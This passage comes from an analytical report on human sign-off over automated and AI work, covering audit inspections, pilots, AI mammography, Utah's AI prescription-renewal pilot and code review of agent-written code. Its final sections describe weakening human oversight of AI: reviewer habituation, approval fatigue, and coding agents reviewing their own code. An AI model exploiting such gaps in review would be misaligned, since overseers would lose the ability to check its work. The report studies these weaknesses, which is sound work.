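Smaller firms do worse, with 2025 audit deficiency rates of 34 percent at BDO and 33 percent at Grant Thornton, the next two firms by size. Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB reported rates of 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024, and its staff saw further improvement in 2025 (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). Inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage-firm audits they examined in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, 2026, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*).

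These rates do not apply to audits in general. The PCAOB picks most audits because it thinks they carry a high risk of error, for instance because the company is large or complicated, and adds some at random. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits. One hundred are risky and 30 percent of those are deficient, while only 5 percent of the other 900 are. If inspectors pick 50 risky audits and 10 ordinary ones:

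- true share deficient = (30 + 45) / 1,000 = 7.5 percent;
- share inspectors would expect to find = (15 + 0.5) / 60 = about 26 percent.

The bias can also run the other way, because inspectors usually examine only parts of each audit and may miss faults elsewhere.

Selection also makes comparisons over time difficult. The fall to 8 percent in 2025 is too large to be chance. At Ernst & Young, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 18 of 64 audits in 2024 and three of 64 in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. But easier inspections would lower the rate just as better audits would, and the inspectors may have changed more than the auditors. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a commentary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calculates that the earlier trend would have lowered the Big Four's rate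 only to 17 percent, and notes that the regulator has not explained the rest of the fall. Ellis (2026) reports that the PCAOB's leadership was replaced and its budget cut under deregulatory pressure from the Trump administration.

There is better evidence that inspection keeps auditors careful. Some foreign governments used to block the PCAOB from inspecting local auditors of companies listed in the United States, while others allowed it. Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors open to inspection were more likely than the others to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Both groups had to sign the same kind of opinion, so the signature alone cannot explain the difference. But inspection does not guarantee good work, since the Big Four's deficiency rate more than doubled between 2020 and 2022 while inspections continued.

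### How much pilots fly by hand

Aviation authorities have known for years that airline pilots seldom fly by hand, but they have had trouble determining how often they do. In a survey that *The New York Times* reported in 2015, Boeing 777 pilots estimated that they flew manually for about seven minutes on a typical flight, and Airbus pilots for about half as long. Seven minutes is about 1.5 percent of an eight-hour flight.

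In 2013 the FAA told airlines that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. Three years later the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reviewed the FAA's oversight and concluded that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew manually and had no adequate way to assess how well they monitored the automation. The FAA published further advice on practising manual flight in 2022, but an advisory document does not oblige airlines to measure how long their pilots fly by hand.

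Flight recorders log whether the autopilot is on, and many airlines routinely analyse the recordings for events such as an unstable approach or an excessive rate of descent. American airlines take part in these programmes voluntarily, and the FAA generally receives combined data that does not identify the pilots. This encourages airlines and pilots to cooperate, but makes it harder for the regulator to find a pilot whose skills have faded.

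Flight data shows little about how well pilots monitor a working autopilot. Some airlines learn more by putting trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights, but crews that know they are being watched may behave differently, as French crews did during official inspections. Airlines can test monitoring more directly in a simulator by making an instrument fail and timing the pilots' response, as Casner and colleagues did.

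### Telling a good machine from an inattentive signer

A signer who almost never disagrees with a machine may have an excellent machine or may not be checking its outputs. Suppose signers in two offices each change 2 percent of the machine's outputs, and all their changes are correct.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's error rate | 2 percent | 10 percent |
| Signer's catch rate | 100 percent | 20 percent |
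| Outputs changed | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| Outputs still wrong after sign-off | 0 percent | 8 percent |

The agreement rate is 98 percent in both offices. More of the same data would not resolve the ambiguity, whether the records cover insurance claims, prescriptions or approvals of software changes. Frequent disagreement is just as ambiguous, as the allergy and kidney alerts show.

A very short time per item can show that the signer did not review it, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a longer time cannot show that the signer did.

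To estimate the catch rate, a second expert can re-examine a random sample of the approved outputs without seeing the first signer's decision. Suppose a signer handles 10,000 outputs and correctly changes 200. The expert checks 500 of the 9,800 that the signer approved and finds ten errors, or 2 percent:

- errors the signer missed = 0.02 × 9,800 = about 196;
- catch rate = 200 / (200 + 196) = about 51 percent.

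The expert has to be independent, because the calculation will overstate the catch rate if the expert and the signer tend to overlook the same kind of error. Van Terheyden's second reviewer worked for Cigna and repeated the first decision, while an outside reviewer overturned it.

Re-checking also takes more work as machines improve. If an expert examines n randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Showing that fewer than one output in 1,000 is wrong therefore takes about 3,000 checks without an error, and showing fewer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Planted errors avoid this problem, because 50 of them are enough to estimate the signer's catch rate roughly, however rare real errors become. But they measure only whether the signer catches the kinds of error the tester thought to plant.

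## What happened when sign-off rules were tightened, loosened or lifted

When a sign-off rule changes, researchers can compare results under the old and new rules instead of inferring the signer's contribution from agreement rates. The 1981 task force on cockpit crews made a similar comparison, but its two groups mostly flew different aircraft and routes. A fair comparison needs two groups that differ only in the rule, and random assignment is the best way to get them. If a rule changes for a whole country at once, researchers can measure the change in results in the group it affected and subtract the change over the same years in a group it did not affect. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new rule.

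### Naming the lead auditor

Until 2009, a British audit report usually carried only the firm's signature. For financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008, the partner who led the audit also had to sign in his or her own name. Carcello and Li (2013) compared British companies before and after the change, and also with companies in countries whose rules had not changed. After the change, British auditors more often qualified their opinions, stating reservations about the accounts. Companies' profits also contained fewer unexplained accounting adjustments, which can be a sign of manipulation. Audit fees rose, either because partners did more work or because they charged for the added personal risk.

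The first personally signed reports appeared during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious. The comparison with foreign companies corrects for this only if the crisis affected both groups in the same way. Blay and colleagues (2014) studied a similar Dutch requirement from 2006, before the crisis, and found no clear improvement.

In the United States, the PCAOB considered requiring a personal signature. For audit reports issued from 31 January 2017, it instead requires firms to name the lead partner in a public filing. Cunningham and colleagues (2019) compared the affected companies with several groups the rule did not affect, and found little evidence of better audits or higher fees.

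These designs are reasonable for a causal claim, but they measure the effect of publishing a signer's name, not of having a signer. Before the name was published, the partner already led the audit and could lose the right to practise. An extra demand for accountability made little difference to Mosier and Skitka's airline pilots either. If naming the partner has any effect, it is probably small or depends on how likely investors and regulators are to use the name.

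### One radiologist instead of two

European screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram. MASAI, a Swedish trial, tested whether AI could replace the second reader for most women. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women, screened in 2021 and 2022, to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score and the areas the software had marked.

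Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. Gommers and colleagues (2026) later reported the interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. Interval cancers are the best available sign of what the readers missed.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
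| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings. One can estimate a catch rate for each group by treating the interval cancers as the ones that screening missed:

- with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5 percent;
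- two radiologists: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8 percent.

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the rate in the AI group was plausibly anywhere from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure as no worse if they could show that it raised the rate by no more than 20 percent, so it passed narrowly. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would have surfaced at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

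Because the women were assigned at random, MASAI supports a strong causal claim about the whole procedure. But without a third group read by one unaided radiologist, it cannot separate the effect of removing the second reader from that of showing the AI's findings to the first. The result is still much better than those Fenton and Lehman found for older detection software, and it suggests that the automation bias Dratsch measured does not cancel the benefit when the AI is good. At least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial does not show what would happen if nobody did.

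### Technicians in place of pharmacists

Hospitals have also transferred a sign-off to less qualified staff. A pharmacy technician fills trays or containers with medicines, and a pharmacist traditionally checks that each holds the right drug and dose. Several American states let a second, specially trained technician do this check. Adams and colleagues (2011) reviewed 11 studies and found that technicians' checks were 99.6 percent accurate on average, compared with 99.3 percent for pharmacists.

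Accuracy is a weak measure when errors are rare. If one dose in 200 is wrong, a checker who approves everything without looking is right 99.5 percent of the time. The studies do show that the pharmacist's extra training made no visible difference in this task.

Andreski and colleagues (2018) studied a similar change in Iowa community pharmacies. Errors did not rise significantly when technicians took over the final check, and pharmacists spent more of their time on patient care. The study compared a few volunteer pharmacies before and after the change, so it is much weaker evidence than MASAI and could have missed a modest increase in errors.

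The states had split pharmacists' approval into two parts, so pharmacists could stop checking that the container matches the prescription. Technicians do that check, while pharmacists still judge whether the drug suits the patient.

### Eye screening with no doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. A primary-care clinic takes the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. No doctor has to interpret the images. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it on 819 patients against a specialist reading centre that used more detailed images. It detected 87 percent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of the others. It therefore misses about one case in eight, and in a clinic nobody would check those photographs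 again.

AI screening should be compared with what these patients would otherwise get, which for many is no eye examination at all. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI examination during a clinic visit or to a referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, all of the first group had been examined, compared with 22 percent of the second. Because assignment was random, the trial supports the claim that AI screening at the clinic gets more young people examined. Much of the gain probably came from saving them a second appointment, which a clinic could also have done by sending photographs of their eyes to a specialist elsewhere.

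The manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, has accepted liability for the software's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. This fits the prediction that a sign-off rule can end once someone else takes the blame. But adoption was slow after the software was permitted. Wu and colleagues (2023) found about 15,000 claims for AI eye examinations in a large American insurance database between January 2021 and June 2023. The United States has more than 30 million people with diabetes.

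### Normal images without a radiologist

In March 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which issues reports on chest X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence. Radiologists report the rest. Oxipit proposed removing radiologist sign-off in stages at each hospital. ChestLink would first be tested on old X-rays, then issue reports for a radiologist to confirm, and only then report unsupervised. Oxipit expected to automate reporting for 15 to 40 percent of a hospital's chest X-rays.

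Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested the software on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It would have cleared 130 of them, of which 120 really were normal:

- share of all X-rays correctly cleared = 120 / 1,529 = about 8 percent;
- share of cleared X-rays with an abnormality = 10 / 130 = about 8 percent.

Only one of the ten abnormalities was critical. The hospitals' own reports had missed a larger share of abnormalities than the software did, although busy radiologists often leave out minor findings. Because this test used old X-rays, it could compare accuracy but not show how patients fare once radiologists stop looking at the images.

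A hospital that automates 8 percent of its chest X-rays still needs nearly as many radiologists, which may help explain why unsupervised reporting has spread slowly. European certification also lets a company sell a product but doesn't change national rules on who may report an image. German breast screening, for example, has required two doctors to read each mammogram.

Blake (2026) writes in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that the German company Vara was certified in September 2026 to report normal mammograms in 32 European countries without a radiologist. The account is secondhand, and Blake does not name any clinic where radiologists have stopped reading these mammograms. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) studied Vara's software among more than 460,000 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used it and 5.7 when they did not.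 But the radiologists chose when to use the software and also read the mammograms it had labelled normal, so the study is weak evidence for removing radiologists.

### How Utah planned to remove the physician

Utah's prescription pilot has an unusually detailed plan for removing human sign-off in stages. In 2024 the state legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can suspend state rules for a company for a limited time. The office's first agreement on prescriptions was with Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant and a telehealth service. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

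All parties had signed the terms in October 2025, and they appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The AI may renew any of 192 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed it. The list includes drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but no controlled substances. A renewal works as follows:

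1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label.
2. The AI compares the prescription with Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions.
3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

The physician's role shrinks in three phases.

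| Phase | Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as review of a 10 percent sample, but the agreement requires review of every case. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot was originally to move to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines moves separately after 250 of its own. If these groups are the nine drug classes in the agreement, physicians will check 2,250 renewals in advance instead of 250, and patients who take rarely prescribed types of drug will wait longest for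 automation.

The office must approve the move to the second phase. The original agreement lists what Doctronic has to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark. The office says clinical tools ordinarily have to meet a numeric agreement rate. An authority that sets a standard before seeing the results is less likely to lower it when the company is impatient to advance.

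In Utah, a physician's name stays on every prescription in all three phases, but in the third phase most of these physicians will not have seen the case. The state licensing division agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the AI approved. That agreement is hard to reconcile with the office's public statement that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". It does protect those physicians from becoming moral crumple zones, at least before the licensing board, though injured patients can still sue.

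### What the 91 percent shows

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they imply:

- the AI recommended renewing 720, and the reviewing physician agreed with about 655 (91 percent) and wanted more information on the other 65;
- the AI passed 280 to a physician, who agreed with about 193 of these referrals (69 percent) and thought the other 87 too cautious.

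A request for more information is not necessarily an error by the AI, and a second physician reviewed those cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two physicians thought the renewal appropriate. So the second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases:

(97 − 91) / 9 = 67 percent.

The 97 percent approval rate is biased in the AI's favor, because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts. The second review could therefore raise the rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also have a second physician review a sample of the cases the first approved.

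The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company gains if they agree with its AI. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they might have had no way of knowing about a symptom it failed to ask about. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, told the medical board that agreement rates alone do not establish safety, and warned of automation bias like that of the residents in Tsai's ECG experiment.

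Reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, according to the office's slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. Agreement between reviewers is a more useful benchmark for the 91 percent than perfect agreement, and the similar rates suggest that some of the disagreement reflects ordinary differences in medical judgement. They do not show that the AI and the physicians are equally safe, since both may overlook the same problem.

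About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

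A clean safety record in the first phase reveals little about the AI on its own, because a physician could stop any dangerous renewal. The number of cases is also small. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewal among the first 250, the true rate could be as high as

3 / 250 = 1.2 percent.

After another 1,000 clean cases, the limit would fall to 3 / 1,250, or about 0.24 percent. At that rate, a service that handled 100,000 renewals a year could still issue 240 dangerous ones. Reviewers who checked 10 percent of renewals in the third phase would find about 24 of these if they caught every error, and usually only after the pharmacy had the prescription.

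### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended immediate suspension. It said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each renewal requires a fresh medical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for years.

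The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It replied that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the board's role was advisory. It also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and objected that they had acted outside a public meeting. The point about physician reviews justifies only the first phase, but the board was mainly concerned about what would happen when those reviews stopped.

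Unlike ALPA in the dispute over the third cockpit seat, the board could not strike or delay the pilot program. It gained some influence afterwards. It set up a working group that meets regularly with the office, and the office removed two drugs from the list, flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (a sedative in some headache medicines). Only flecainide's removal can be traced to public criticism by members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards.

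The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) made a better argument in a May 2026 memorandum. It pointed out that in ordinary primary care, a covering clinician often works through a queue of renewal requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists may also dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The AI should therefore be compared with these hurried renewals and with patients running out of medicine, rather than with a careful appointment. The office conceded that there are few precise figures on how closely clinicians review renewals, so nobody knows how the AI compares with clinicians.

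The memorandum is less convincing on access to patients' medical records. It did not make access compulsory, partly because the drug list excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it also called for laboratory results before some patients could keep renewing blood thinners or the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone, all of which were on the list. For such drugs, records that were not consulted may contain a result that should stop a renewal.

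The memorandum also proposed removing terms of service in which Doctronic denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. This would put more of the blame on the company that profits from automation. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in a medical journal, notes that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and can then check on other health problems. Even a correct renewal can cause a patient to miss that visit, which agreement rates don't measure.

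### Where the pilot stood in late 2026

In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In August, the pilot was still in its first phase, and the state had begun an independent review of the company's data. The first year of the agreement ended in October, and the office could choose to extend it. Ten months after an announcement called the AI autonomous, the available evidence still came from renewals that a physician had approved.

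Federal law might still restrict the pilot. Utah can suspend its own rules but not those of the FDA, which regulates medical devices, including some software. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

Utah meanwhile approved more pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one in which Nolla Health's software diagnoses mild acne and issues a first prescription for a cream or gel. A physician approves the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, reviews the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily after they are issued, and then checks a sample each week. Starting a treatment requires more judgement than renewing one, yet the group needing advance approval is smaller than Doctronic's. The smaller group may be justified because a mistake with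 an acne cream usually does less harm than one with a blood thinner, but 100 cases without an error would rule out only an error rate above 3 percent.

Two other companies, August AI and Expect Fitness, received approval for prescription renewals and pelvic-floor physiotherapy. The office had also asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. With that workload, the state itself could end up approving proposals without careful review.

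None of these pilots, as designed, can show what the physician's approval adds, because a change in errors between phases could also come from a new version of the software, different patients or a change in the drug list. In the second phase, Utah could randomly choose which renewals a physician reviews before they are issued and which afterwards. Other physicians, who did not work for the company and did not know which group a case came from, could then judge the renewals in both groups. This would measure how many harmful renewals the advance check prevents and how many patients it delays, and it would cost the state little more than the reviews it already requires.

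## Human approval in software and AI research today

The most common human approval in software and AI research is code review. A developer usually proposes a change to shared code as a "pull request", and a colleague reviews it before anyone merges it into the main code. At AI companies, people also decide whether to start an expensive training run and whether to release the finished model, and researchers are accountable for the papers they put their names on.

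### What holds each approval in place

| Approval | Basis | Who could drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Code review before merging | Custom and company policy | The company or project |
| Permission prompts from coding agents | Product design | The user, the employer or the maker |
| Go-ahead for a large training run | Company policy and control of the budget | The company |
| Release under a safety framework | Company policy, partly backed by law | The company, within what the law allows |
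| Authors' responsibility for papers | Custom, and the rules of journals and conferences | The journal or conference |

No general American or European law requires a person to review code before a company merges it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, say that software engineering has very few regulatory barriers. Exceptions include the payment-card industry's security standard, which requires companies to review their custom software before release. Elsewhere, code review spread because it was useful and took little time. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, explains that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so review kept pace without anyone planning it.

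Coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks over many steps, also ask users for permission before some actions. Users who see these prompts repeatedly can develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but ordinary coding agents are not in that category.

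A large training run costs so much that a senior manager would have to authorise it even if the company had no safety policy. Developers must notify the EU of the largest models but do not need its permission to train them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a non-binding 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, that no AI system should improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance".

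Release decisions have more legal backing. Under a safety framework, a company tests a new model for dangerous abilities and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Companies first wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but California has required the largest developers to publish one since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. California's law lets companies set their own thresholds and choose who approves a release. The federal government can also intervene, as it did in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

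Authors' responsibility for their papers began as a custom, and many journals and conferences have since made it a rule. They generally refuse to list an AI system as an author because it cannot be held responsible for mistakes.

A laboratory decides on only a few large training runs and releases a year, so the people who approve them can spend weeks on each. Code reviewers have much less time for each change, and the number of changes grows as agents improve.

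### How much code there is to approve

Anthropic stated in a securities filing that its AI model, Claude, wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Suppose a colleague used to spend 30 minutes a day reviewing one engineer's code. To read the new output at the same pace, the colleague would need

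30 × 45 / 60 = 22.5 hours a day.

Anthropic also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's definition, under which Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a broad request while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". They point out that a person can do this without understanding the output. Because the definition includes human approval, the 26 percent figure does not measure how carefully the person reviews the work.

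OpenAI reports that its coding agent, Codex, produces 99.8 percent of the output tokens, or fragments of text, that the company generates each week. But this figure appears to compare Codex with OpenAI's other AI tools rather than with people, who do not produce tokens.

The research group Epoch AI came closer to measuring how much work reviewers have to check. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to write each of 7,524 pull requests merged into Codex's public code between April 2025 and June 2026. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes would have taken more than 24 hours to write.

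Some staff at these companies say they have stopped reading most of the code. "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," wrote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, placed the company at the third of his steps of AI adoption, where automatic reviews check the code and people intervene only for exceptions. Bodkin and colleagues collected these remarks to support their own proposal, so they may have picked the most extreme ones. Still, the remarks fit Anthropic's figures, because a person cannot review code for 22 hours a day.

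Bodkin and colleagues also analysed leading open-source AI projects. As output grew, people wrote fewer review comments per line of code, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. This ratio would fall even if reviewers wrote as many comments as before, so the decline shows that each line is getting less attention but doesn't show that reviewers have become careless.

### Reviewers who approve more over time

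*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people lower their standards as they get used to reviewing agents' code. The study used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that agents such as GitHub Copilot, Devin and Codex submitted to popular open-source projects. It covered the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

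A reviewer on GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, can approve a change, request revisions or just comment. Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late period, and found that the share of approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28 percent became less so. The difference is larger between people's very first reviews and their latest:

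| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9 percent | 42.4 percent |
| Revisions requested | 11.2 percent | 5.6 percent |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Reviewers wrote 22 percent fewer comments and, by the paper's calculation, 28 percent fewer words. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the early period to 13.5 hours in the late one, probably because pull requests waited longer in the queue.

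Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was usually good, settled for approval as their backlog grew, or become habituated, approving by reflex after many uneventful reviews. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56).

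That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on, so better code would produce the same pattern. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the quality of the agents' code.

Yu and colleagues tested some other explanations. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller, so easier reviews are unlikely to account for the change. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. People who reviewed pull requests from several agents became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, but it could also mean that all three agents had improved.

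Another study of the same dataset casts more doubt on habituation. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects with 228 developers in projects without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. But developers in the comparison group may have used AI assistants to write code under their own names, so AI could have contributed to the wider trend too. Developers who worked with agents also wrote longer descriptions of their changes and tested somewhat more.

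Awan found that reviews got faster, while Yu and colleagues found that they came later. Studies of this dataset, AIDev, often conflict. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that they report opposite results on acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents, projects and cut-offs they include. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that review comments showed no change over time in the linguistic markers of usefulness. Repeat reviewers did approve more of the agents' code as the months passed, but it remains unclear whether they were checking less carefully or had fewer problems to find.

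### Companies where reviewers asked for more

In companies, Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found almost the opposite. They used records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams, and compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times, a form of difference-in-differences. The version of November 2026 covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, with data up to August. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives its estimates of what changed after a firm adopted coding agents:

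| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44 percent |
| Pull requests | +35.7 percent |
| Completed tasks | +13.7 percent (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1 percent |
| Time under active review | +58.5 percent |
| Comments per change | +38.6 percent |

Reviewers also sent back a larger share of changes for revision, according to the paper's August version. The number of bugs reported per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff, a software developer, had written a few days earlier that most teams rubber-stamp AI-written code, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He still cautioned that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the number of bug reports is a poor guide to serious outages.

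More comments do not prove that reviewers became more careful, because agents may have given them more faults to find. Suppose that agents raise the share of faulty changes from 10 to 15 percent, while busier reviewers' catch rate falls from 60 to 50 percent:

- faults caught, as a share of all changes: from 0.10 × 0.60 = 6 percent to 0.15 × 0.50 = 7.5 percent;
- faults missed: from 0.10 × 0.40 = 4 percent to 0.15 × 0.50 = 7.5 percent.

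Reviewers would then request more revisions and still let almost twice as many faults through. The steady number of bug reports is evidence against such a large increase, though some faults take months to appear.

Companies cannot easily shorten the review queue by hiring more people. In 82.8 percent of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, compared with 17.2 percent if the firm had picked reviewers at random. A new employee can start writing code with an agent within days but needs much longer to learn a system well enough to judge changes to it.

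### How both findings could hold

Chen and Stratton compare reviews before and after a firm adopted agents, while Yu and colleagues follow people who were already reviewing agents' code. Reviewers could be strict with an unfamiliar agent and relax over the following months. The open-source data fit this account. In January 2025 reviewers approved agents' changes less often than human ones, by 30.7 to 37.8 percent, but by June they approved agents' changes more often. An average over all the months since adoption could hide such a trend. Chen and Stratton could look for it by plotting comments per change against time since adoption.

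The amount of time that reviewers have may matter more than how long they have worked with agents. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms reduced the labour they put into coding by 22.7 percent and increased the labour they put into reviewing by 43.4 percent. Dividing the second figure by the growth in output gives the change in reviewing effort per item:

- per pull request: 1.434 / 1.357 = about 1.06, or 6 percent more;
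- per line of code: 1.434 / 1.44 = about 1.00, or no change.

On average, these firms gave their reviewers enough extra time to keep up. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, and nobody can reassign them to reviewing when the queue grows.

At one company, reviewing capacity did not keep up with the volume of code. In June 2025 its technology chief set engineers the goal of doubling the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company had nearly reached its target and labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-written. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many as before. Automated reviews covered more pull requests than human reviews did, and a growing share of human reviews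 were approvals without a comment.

The company later reversed about the same share of changes as before, so the lighter review did no obvious damage. But with twice as many changes, the number of reversals also roughly doubled, and people reverse only the mistakes they notice. The target counted merged changes, much as Cigna's score for its medical directors counted cases, and neither measured how well people had checked the changes or cases.

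### Agents that review their own code

Many organisations now use agents as reviewers too. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and 47 percent said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if managers conclude that human reviewers are overloaded and that an agent's review of its own code is not enough.

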